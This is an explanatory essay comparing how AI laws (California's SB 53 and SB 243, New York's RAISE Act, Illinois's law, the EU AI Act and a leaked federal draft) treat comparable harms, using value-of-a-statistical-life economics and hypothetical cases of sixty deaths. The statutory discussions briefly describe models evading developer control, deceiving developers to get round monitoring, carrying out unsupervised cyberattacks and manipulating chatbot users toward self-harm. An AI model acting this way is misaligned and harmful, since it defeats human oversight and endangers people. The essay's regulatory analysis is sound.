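# Should AI Risk Regulation Treat Comparable Harms Consistently?

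## What would it mean to treat comparable harms consistently?

Every safety regulator has to decide how much effort to demand to prevent each kind of harm. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face that choice for chatbots, automated decisions in public services and the most capable general-purpose models. People who call for consistency want regulators to respond similarly to similar harms. But consistency can mean several things, and a government that satisfies one meaning can violate another.

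Two imaginary deaths show why people want comparable harms treated consistently. In one, an AI system that controls part of a city's gas network misreads a sensor, causing an explosion that kills a resident. In the other, a man asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a medicine he can take, gets a wrong answer and dies. The European Union's AI Act lists critical infrastructure as a high-risk use. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), once the high-risk duties take effect, the provider of the gas system will have to manage its risks throughout the product's life and pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before sale. After that, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. A chatbot outside the high-risk list has much lighter transparency duties, unless it falls under the Act's ban on manipulative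 techniques that cause significant harm.

The Act classifies the two systems by their use. This may be a mistake, but it could also be justified, because a gas explosion can kill everyone on a street and the man could have asked a pharmacist. Discussing the question requires some terms, most of which economists developed to study roads, factories and pollution.

### Risk and the value of a statistical life

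A risk is a possible harm, described by its likelihood and severity. When nobody can calculate the likelihood, some writers call it uncertainty instead, and Fry argues that certain AI technologies fall into this category. Across a population, a risk of death can be expressed as a number of expected deaths. If a million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk, one death is expected on average, which economists call one statistical life. Nobody knows in advance who will die. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, contrasts this with the identified victim, a known person whose death is certain unless someone acts. A rule for chatbots protects statistical lives, even though news coverage of a chatbot death concerns an identified victim.

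The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the sum a government assigns to preventing one death. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them, so the VSL is $10 million. This figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not on what they would accept in exchange for dying or pay to rescue a particular person.

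Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. Other things being equal, dangerous jobs have to pay more to attract workers. Economists estimate how much more by comparing pay with fatality rates, controlling for the worker's characteristics and other features of the job. If workers require an extra $700 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, dividing $700 by that risk gives $7 million, which is also the median Viscusi reports from wage studies around the world. Economists use surveys where market data are missing or unstable, as in Britain, where wage studies gave wildly varying results.

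Workers who mind danger less tend to take the most dangerous jobs, so wage studies of those jobs produce low VSLs. Black workers in the United States face larger risks than white workers and receive less extra pay for them, and Viscusi infers that the two groups face different job offers. A VSL taken from wages therefore reflects some of the labour market's inequalities, although agencies mostly limit this effect by applying one average to everyone.

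Current American figures for the value of a statistical life are close together. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. For the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for risks reduced in 2026. It starts from a review of studies with a midpoint of $9.0 million in 2013 dollars and adjusts for inflation and income. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of the analysis. Although the central figures are similar, they are quite uncertain, and the HHS range runs from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

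An agency can use a VSL in a cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's costs and benefits in money. Take a rule that costs $50 million and lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people. It prevents ten statistical deaths, worth $141 million at the HHS figure, so it passes. The cost per life saved, meaning the rule's net cost divided by the deaths it prevents, is $5 million. Benefits exceed costs exactly when the cost per life saved is below the VSL, so the two calculations are the same test. Neither accounts for who pays and who gains, which EPA treats as a reason to supplement the test with other information.

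### Four demands under one name

People may want consistency to mean that the same outcome gets the same value. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance telling its analysts to run a secondary calculation that valued a child's statistical life at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the Commission objected that other agencies use a single value, that the evidence came from four studies of groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value assigned to a person's life would halve at eighteen. It added that an agency may still choose to put children first as a matter of policy, but should do so openly and without changing the benefit figures.

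Whether lives are valued consistently depends on the unit. If everyone has the same value of a statistical life (VSL), each remaining year of an old person's life counts for more than a year of a young person's. An old person's life counts for less if each year of life has the same value, such as the $611,000 that HHS uses at a 3% discount rate. Viscusi thinks either approach can be defended as fair. In 2003, EPA tried reducing the value for older people by 37% in its analysis of an air pollution proposal, but dropped the reduction after protests against the "senior discount".

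Governments often treat comparable harms inconsistently without meaning to. Cubi-Molla, Mott and colleagues (2023), in *Resource allocation in public sector programmes*, found that departments of the same government used different values for life and health. As a remedy, the UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of evidence-based values, which it expects would increase effort in some areas and reduce it in others. A shared value is also of little help when an agency doesn't count deaths in money at all. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency stopped because its old estimates had conveyed too much certainty. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, replies that leaving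 the benefits out suggests they are zero. For one earlier particle standard, EPA had estimated benefits of more than $22 billion in 2032, against costs of about $590 million.

A different kind of consistency applies to spending. Under the equal-marginal rule, the last dollar spent on each programme should prevent the same amount of harm. Agencies can break this rule even if they use the same value of a statistical life. Suppose a roads agency and a chemicals agency both set that value at $14 million. The roads agency stops after funding the measures that cost $1 million per life saved, while the chemicals agency continues to measures that cost $13 million. Every measure passes a cost-benefit test, but if the next road measure would cost $2 million per life saved, the last of the chemicals money would have saved more people if spent on roads.

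Others care most about the individual, and want the same maximum tolerable risk for everybody. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) traces this idea to the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the sake of society. So even a system of caps can deliberately include a tenfold difference. Between the cap and a level of about one in a million, HSE weighs costs against benefits, giving extra weight to safety. It admits that the caps rarely affect what industries do, because most already keep risks far lower.

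A common cap also requires a common way of measuring. Viscusi describes how EPA has estimated exposure to chemicals by using high-end values for several terms in one formula. If three independent terms are each set at a level that the true value exceeds only 5% of the time, the chance that all three true values are that high is 1 in 8,000. Another agency that used average values would get a much lower estimate for the same chemical, so the two agencies could apply the same cap and get quite different results.

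Finally, rules differ in who bears the burden of proof. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to show first that it is safe and effective. For benzene in the workplace, the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the regulator had to show a "significant" risk before it could act. The same doubtful evidence would therefore keep a drug off the market but leave a chemical in use in factories. The AI Act's conformity assessment treats high-risk systems more like drugs, since the provider has to demonstrate compliance before sale. Wherever the burden falls, regulators can still be too strict or too lenient. Viscusi observes that US drug regulators fear approving a bad drug more than rejecting a good one, because they get more blame for it, and he argues that the two errors should be given equal weight.

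These demands come apart in ordinary cases. In the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, as Viscusi describes it, a lifetime risk above 1 in 10,000 to any one person makes a clean-up mandatory. Between that and 1 in 100,000 officials have discretion, and below it they leave the site alone. The number of people near the site plays no part, and the person at risk may be a hypothetical future resident. (Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, was baffled by a plan to make a swamp safe for children who would eat its dirt, when there were no children there.) Here are three invented sites, each of which would cost $20 million to make completely safe:

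| Site | People exposed | Lifetime risk to each | Statistical deaths prevented | Cost per life saved | Result under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 | $2 million | Mandatory clean-up |
| Hamlet | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | $2 billion | Mandatory clean-up |
| City water supply | 2,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 10 | $2 million | No clean-up |

The threshold is consistent in that it gives every individual the same maximum risk, but it spends money inconsistently. It requires spending a thousand times more per life saved in the hamlet than in the town, and it leaves the city's water untreated even though saving a life there would cost as little as in the town. An official who went by cost per life saved would clean up the water in the town and the city, but not in the hamlet. The hamlet's fifty people would then keep a risk forty times as high as the one removed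 from the city, only because they have few neighbours.

### The equal-marginal rule in numbers

Of the four demands, the one about spending has had the most influence on economists. Its appeal is that meeting it can save more lives with the same money. Suppose road barriers save one life for every $1 million spent and chemical clean-ups save one for every $50 million. Moving $100 million from the clean-ups to the barriers would save 100 people, while two people whom the clean-ups would have saved would die, for a net gain of 98 lives.

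Viscusi derives the principle from individual choice. Someone who can buy a little more safety at work, in a car or through health care will shift money between them until an extra dollar reduces risk by the same amount in each, because until then they could get more safety without spending more. A society that wants the most safety for its money should do the same.

Programmes should be compared by their marginal cost, the cost of saving the next life, because average costs can mislead. Suppose the barrier programme has spent $100 million and saved 100 lives, an average of $1 million per life, but has now dealt with every dangerous bend, so that further barriers on straight roads would cost $60 million per life. The clean-up programme has averaged $50 million per life, but has one leaking tank left where $4 million would save a life. The next $4 million should go to the tank, even though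 the barrier programme has the lower average cost.

Returns on spending to reduce risk can fall steeply. Viscusi cites research on a large sample of US hazardous waste sites, which found that 10% of the spending would eliminate over 99% of the cancer risk. If so, the other 90% buys less than 1% of the reduction, and removing each unit of risk with that money costs at least 890 times as much. Breyer popularised the general claim that removing the last tenth of a risk takes nine-tenths of the cost, though Viscusi calls that claim impressionistic.

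Let R(x) be the lives saved by spending x on roads and C(y) the lives saved by spending y on clean-ups. If the total budget is fixed, returns diminish and both programmes keep some money, the two together save the most lives where R′(x) = C′(y), meaning an extra dollar saves as many lives in one as in the other. The gain of 98 lives holds only if the cost per life saved stays constant in both programmes across the whole $100 million. More likely, the cost rises for barriers as the good sites run out and falls for clean-ups as the programme drops its worst projects first. The transfer should stop when the two marginal costs meet, perhaps at $8 million per life. The rule also doesn't determine how much to spend per life. A country satisfies it whether it spends $1 million or $100 million on the last life saved in every programme, and choosing between those amounts takes a VSL or something like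 it.

A bigger weakness of the example is that it assumes someone can move the money. That is easy within a single road-safety budget, but the cost of a regulation mostly falls on companies and reaches the public as higher prices. If a government repeals a clean-up rule that costs industry $100 million, the money goes back to chemical firms and their customers, who have no particular reason to spend it on road barriers. Two people then die and no one else is saved. Likewise, an AI developer that no longer has to run a safety test keeps the saving. To gain the 98 lives, the government would have to raise the $100 million some other way and spend it on roads, which it could perhaps have done without repealing the rule.

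The example also assumes that the estimates are right, that the programmes are independent, and that a death from a chemical is the same kind of loss as a death on the road. Economists who used the argument against American regulation relied on long tables of costs per life saved, and critics dispute both the tables and the conclusions drawn from them.

### What could make two harms comparable

All four demands apply to harms that are alike, but harms can be alike in some ways and different in others. The gas explosion and the wrong dose have similar outcomes in that both end in a death, but one victim may have lost fifty years of life and the other five. Harms can also differ in probability, including how the deaths cluster. Viscusi asks whether a policy with an even chance of preventing either 10 cancers or 100 is equivalent to one that prevents 55 for certain, which is the same number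 on average. The cause may differ too, since a machine may malfunction or work as designed for somebody who means to kill.

Risks of the same size can differ in whether people consent to them. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, point out that a day of downhill skiing, a day of construction work and about 20 litres of water with arsenic at the old US legal limit all carried roughly the same risk of death, a little under one in a million. People are free not to ski, but they take construction jobs under economic pressure and often with little information, and hardly anyone chooses the public water supply. It may also matter who the victim is (a child, a worker, a user of the product, a passer-by) and how good the evidence is, which ranges from decades of accident records to a guess about a machine that nobody has built yet. People who agree on every fact about two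 deaths may still disagree about whether any of these differences justifies a different rule.

Their answers tend to follow one of three views. Viscusi and Breyer treat consistency as a matter of efficiency, because money spent inefficiently in one place could have saved more people elsewhere. Breyer compares support for a very expensive asbestos rule to paying an extra $20,000 for a car that is only marginally safer. Others see consistency as a matter of fairness, because a person's claim to protection should not depend on which agency is in charge or how many neighbours share the danger. HSE's caps are based on this view, and as the hamlet shows, it can require spending that is unjustified on efficiency grounds. Heinzerling and Ackerman reject the common measure itself. They argue that if life has no price, then a millionth of it has no price either, and that what people pay as consumers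 is a poor guide to what they want as citizens. They cite the philosopher Mark Sagoff's students, who opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but planned to ski there if someone built it.

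## Where do AI laws treat similar harms differently?

Which AI laws apply to a death already depends on its cause and on whether other people died in the same event. In autumn 2025, California's governor signed two laws about AI that might kill people. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) deals with disasters involving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. SB 243, signed two weeks later, covers companion chatbots, some of whose users may be suicidal. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws that season, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Other states have divided the subject in the same way. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes some state bills that target frontier models and others that target particular uses, such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

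### What California counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 requires developers to plan for "catastrophic risk", and most of its duties depend on how it defines that term. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

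- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute then excludes some risks. A developer need not count information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Nor must it count lawful activity of the federal government, or harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices is not property damage, so a model that caused a $10 billion stock market loss would not reach the financial threshold through that loss.

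The thresholds give odd results at the edges, since 51 serious injuries are enough to meet them but 50 deaths are not. The thresholds for people and property are closer than one might expect. At HHS's central value of $14.1 million per death, 51 deaths equal $719 million, and $1 billion equals about 71 deaths (or 47 to 152 across HHS's range). But the two kinds of loss are counted separately, so a cyberattack that killed 49 people and destroyed $999 million of property would meet neither threshold, despite total losses of about $1.69 billion at the same value per death.

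The words "single incident" matter more than the exact numbers. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone release a germ that kills 5,000 people. That is five expected deaths a year, and the developer has to address the risk, provided that 1 in 1,000 is "material". A model that predictably contributes to 60 separate deaths a year creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, although its expected toll is twelve times higher.

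### What developers have to do about it

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides which capabilities would be dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

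California's SB 53 requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard they must meet, which the Assembly committee calls "a very light-touch approach". A developer could publish a weak framework and comply with it. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, but lawmakers removed the audits and cut the maximum to $1 million. That maximum applies to each violation, according to the forum user tlevin in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* (2025). The state's Attorney General enforces the law, and a company that breaks its own published framework commits a violation.

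SB 53 uses a different measure of harm for incident reports. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers two kinds of incident that kill or injure even one person: loss of control of a frontier model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round monitoring, even if no one has been hurt, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

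SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. In its whistleblower provisions, now *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law), such an incident can involve any foundation model, including one below the computing threshold, and includes theft of a model's weights that leads only to property damage. An incident can therefore meet this definition when the company has no duty to report it to the state.

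### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

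The main differences are in enforcement. New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, and the office can adopt rules to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Developers have 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* notes that injured people cannot sue under the Act. The legislature's findings, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is a kind of consistency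 principle, though the Act's operative duties begin only above the threshold.

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes all three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits, a requirement that California dropped. As in California, most obligations fall on companies with revenues above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't apply until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.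 If so, that standard uses California's list of causes and has the same omissions.

### Europe's wider net

One set of rules in the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could have large effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that these effects could spread at scale. The Act's definitions don't include a death toll. The Act presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, adds that European regulators can designate smaller models directly, and that the EU's list of risks includes societal ones, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which American bills leave out.

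Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A single death counts as a serious incident if an AI system led to it "directly or indirectly". Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

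A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can comply. Every signatory has to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three overlap with SB 53. The fourth has no American counterpart, but it concerns the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which is different from a chatbot talking one user into self-harm. Signatories also agree to report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved.

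The Act's high-risk duties cover a product such as the imaginary gas system, whatever model it uses, but they have not yet taken effect. The ban on manipulative techniques already applies, with fines of up to 7% of turnover.

### Chatbots that keep people company

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots at the scale of a single conversation. It defines them as AI systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. The definition excludes customer service bots and video game characters that can discuss only the game. It could cover a general-purpose assistant with memory and a friendly manner, though the statute doesn't name products.

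The operator of a companion chatbot may not let it talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring suicidal users to crisis services. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is AI. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also provide reminders to take a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's Attorney General enforces a similar law, which took effect in November 2025.

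SB 243 therefore has more definite requirements than SB 53 and gives victims a right that SB 53 does not, even though the harm SB 243 covers may be a single death. The table compares the laws.

| Law | Harm and threshold | Causes | Who must act | Main duties and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Help with listed weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, mostly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents. Up to $1 million per violation |
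| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Much as in California | As in California, with faster reports. Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, main duties 2028) | Very similar to California | Very similar to California | Mostly developers with revenue above $500 million | Framework, incident reports and third-party audits |
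| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Large effects on health, safety, rights or society; no number | Open-ended, with four risks named in the code | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated models | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents. Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (not yet applicable) | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights; no number | Any, within a listed use | Mainly the system's provider | Manage risks, pass a conformity assessment, report incidents. Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
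| California SB 243 (in force) | Suicide, self-harm and harm to minors; no number | Conversation with a companion chatbot | The chatbot's operator | Suicide-prevention protocol, disclosures, breaks for minors. Private lawsuits |

### Four ways for sixty people to die

The effect of these definitions is easiest to see when the number of deaths stays the same. In each hypothetical case below, 60 people die, and the model is large enough and its developer rich enough for every frontier law to apply.

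| Cause of the 60 deaths | SB 53 catastrophic risk? | SB 243? | Incident report under the EU rules for general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate suicides over a year, after conversations with one chatbot | Almost certainly not | Yes, if it is a companion chatbot | Possibly, for each death |
| One fatal error by an AI agent | Probably not | No | Yes |
| A nerve agent made with a model's help | Yes | No | Yes |
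| A cyberattack by an unsupervised agent | Yes | No | Yes |

The suicides don't meet California's test, for two reasons. They are 60 separate incidents, unless a court treated the release of a defective model as a single incident, and the chatbot did none of the things the law lists. Deliberately encouraging a suicide is a felony for a human in California, but it is a separate offence from murder, and SB 53 doesn't list it. New York and Illinois follow California, so the developer would have no duty under any of the three states' frontier laws to plan for these deaths.

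SB 243 would apply if the product counts as a companion chatbot. The operator needed a protocol before the first of the 60 conversations, and relatives might be able to sue if it had none. From July 2027, operators must also send the state an annual report on their protocols and how many times they referred users to crisis services, but the report doesn't have to include the number of users who died. Under the EU's rules, each suicide could be a serious incident if the provider had reason to think that the model contributed. That may be hard to establish for somebody who was already ill, and the Act contains little guidance on it. The ban on manipulation might also apply, but only if the chatbot used manipulative or deceptive techniques, and merely agreeing with a desperate person may not count.

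The fatal error could involve an AI agent that manages the drug pumps in a group of hospitals. (An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction.) One night it updates every pump with the wrong concentration, and 60 patients die. This single incident causes more than 50 deaths, but no one made a weapon, and the agent attacked nothing and stayed within its permissions. The incident could therefore qualify only under the clause about conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it. Murder in California requires malice, and a nurse who made the same mistake would face at most a manslaughter charge, which is not on the list. Malice can include conscious disregard for life, so if the agent's records showed that it had noted the danger and gone ahead, the reasoning prosecutors use for humans might also apply to it. The statute does not explain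 how to determine whether a machine acted with malice.

It is also unclear whether the developer would have to report the pump deaths in California. The developer must report a "loss of control" that causes even one death, but the definition doesn't explain what losing control means. The error wouldn't count if it means that the model resisted or escaped its operators, but would count if it means only that the model did something harmful that nobody could stop in time. California might therefore receive a report about these 60 deaths even though the developer never had to plan for them. In Europe the developer would have to report them in any case. The maker of the pump system could also have high-risk duties there in future, since the Act covers AI safety components in many medical devices.

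The nerve agent is the clearest case because chemical weapons are on the list. A large developer therefore has to describe beforehand how it assesses and reduces this risk, and report the incident afterwards. But the weapons clause applies only if the model gave "expert-level" help and the recipe was not available elsewhere in similar form, and a developer could dispute both conditions. If the killer had used the model to design a conventional bomb and killed the same 60 people, the weapons clause would not apply. Neither would the other two clauses, because a human did the killing and the model did not evade anyone's control.

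Finally, suppose an agent acting alone breaks into a power company's network and shuts off electricity to several hospitals, where 60 people die. SB 53 covers this as a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal had started the agent with one sentence and then left it unsupervised, coverage would depend on what counts as "meaningful". If the criminal had approved every step, the clause would not apply, though the damage would be the same. So a person's involvement doesn't prevent coverage for weapons, but meaningful oversight does for cyberattacks. Whether a person's intent should affect how much effort regulators demand is a separate question, but these clauses don't treat intent consistently.

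### The dispute over the EU's risk categories

Europe's rules depend less on the cause of a death, but critics object to how they classify products. The AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, yet it classifies most systems by their area of use, such as employment or education. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers agrees that regulation should be based on risk but argues that important parts of the Act are not. He objects that legislators drew up the Act's categories with little empirical evidence, considered the risks of AI systems but not their benefits, and relied on fixed categories instead of case-by-case assessment.

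For example, a program that ranks job applicants for a bakery with six employees is in a high-risk category. A general-purpose chatbot that gives medical advice to millions of people may not be, because its provider didn't build it for a medical purpose. Most of the chatbot's obligations come from the separate rules for large models. Nobody had to measure how many people either product harms before classifying it, so there is no reason to expect these categories to satisfy the equal-marginal rule.

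The best defence of the categories is that a developer can look up its duties before it builds anything. A test based on measured risk would require accident data, which don't exist for a new product, and firms would have a strong incentive to underestimate their own risks. Many of the harms, such as unfair treatment in a job application, are also hard to express as probability times severity. The lists are also somewhat flexible. A provider can show that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. The European Commission can add or remove uses, and must consider the severity and likelihood of harm when it does. Ebers himself thinks that guidelines and technical standards could align the Act more closely with actual risk without a new law.

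That defence is fairly strong for the first version of the lists but weakens over time. As incident reports arrive, the Commission will have evidence the original drafters lacked, and the categories will be hard to justify if it doesn't use that evidence.

### Rules for agents

None of the laws in the table has a category for AI agents. The EU's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", so it includes agents along with nearly all other AI systems. SB 53 comes closer, because two of its three clauses, on unsupervised conduct and on evading control, describe things that mainly agents could do. Those clauses cover an agent that commits crimes or escapes control, but not one that tries to do its job and does it badly, as with the pumps.

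Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, addresses agents through liability. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the grounds that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The hospital and the developer could still argue that they had been careful or that someone else was at fault.

Congress has become more interested in AI agents since a series of intrusions in 2026. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed-door session for his colleagues. The speakers were to include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. House Democrats were also preparing a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, in case they won control of the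 chamber. These efforts respond to cyberattacks, the kind of agent harm that the state laws already list.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

An injured person can still sue where no statute imposes a duty. Ordinary liability law has no threshold of 50 victims and no list of causes. A plaintiff must show that a product was defective or a company was careless, and that this caused the injury. Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots came before legislation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in 2024, a mother in Florida sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused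 the death.

Causation is the hardest part of such cases. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, so a defendant's carelessness does not count as the legal cause of the death, though there are exceptions. The question came up again in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in California in August 2025. His parents blame a defect in ChatGPT's design, while OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued, among other things, that he had misused the product by breaking its terms of use. A regulator with different rules for misuse and accidents would have to settle that dispute before it knew which rule applied.

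Liability can make the treatment of harms more consistent, because in principle each of the 60 deaths in any of the four cases could lead to a claim, but in practice the results would differ. The families of the 60 hospital patients could sue together over one software update with a clear record, while the families of the 60 people who died by suicide would each have to prove a separate case from private conversations. If someone murdered the 60 with a nerve agent, the murderer's crime would give the developer a defence, though its exact form would vary by state. A lawsuit also comes after the death. The threat of one may give companies a reason to take care, but it doesn't let anyone examine a model before release.

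### The draft bill of October 2026

The threshold of 50 people and $1 billion may soon matter much more than it does in California. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

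Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the thresholds mirror California's. But the draft uses them to decide whether anyone may stop a model, while California uses them to decide what a company has to write about. The draft also covers a narrower range of causes, at least as the press describes them. The nerve agent would not qualify because it is a chemical weapon, and neither would the pump error or the suicides. Of the four cases, only the cyberattack would clearly fit. Even for the cyberattack, the government would have to show beforehand that the danger was imminent, which is difficult when a model is capable of an attack but nobody knows who will start one or when.

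The procedure for blocking a model is also demanding. Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would check models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

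TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the threshold, remarking that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently wouldn't be a problem. This objection is weak on its own, because any threshold leaves some harms just below it, and it makes sense to reserve the power to ban a product for large dangers while lighter rules deal with small ones. The objection is stronger when combined with another clause, which would prevent any other federal department or agency from suspending a model. No federal body could then halt a model that threatened to kill 49 people, however certain the deaths.

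Hashim compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft sets no standards or licensing for them. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Both bills would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, while leaving child-safety laws in place. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the FRONTIER Act's June discussion draft limited this override to three years. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than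 it is now. Hashim does consider Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that break out of containment and automated AI research.

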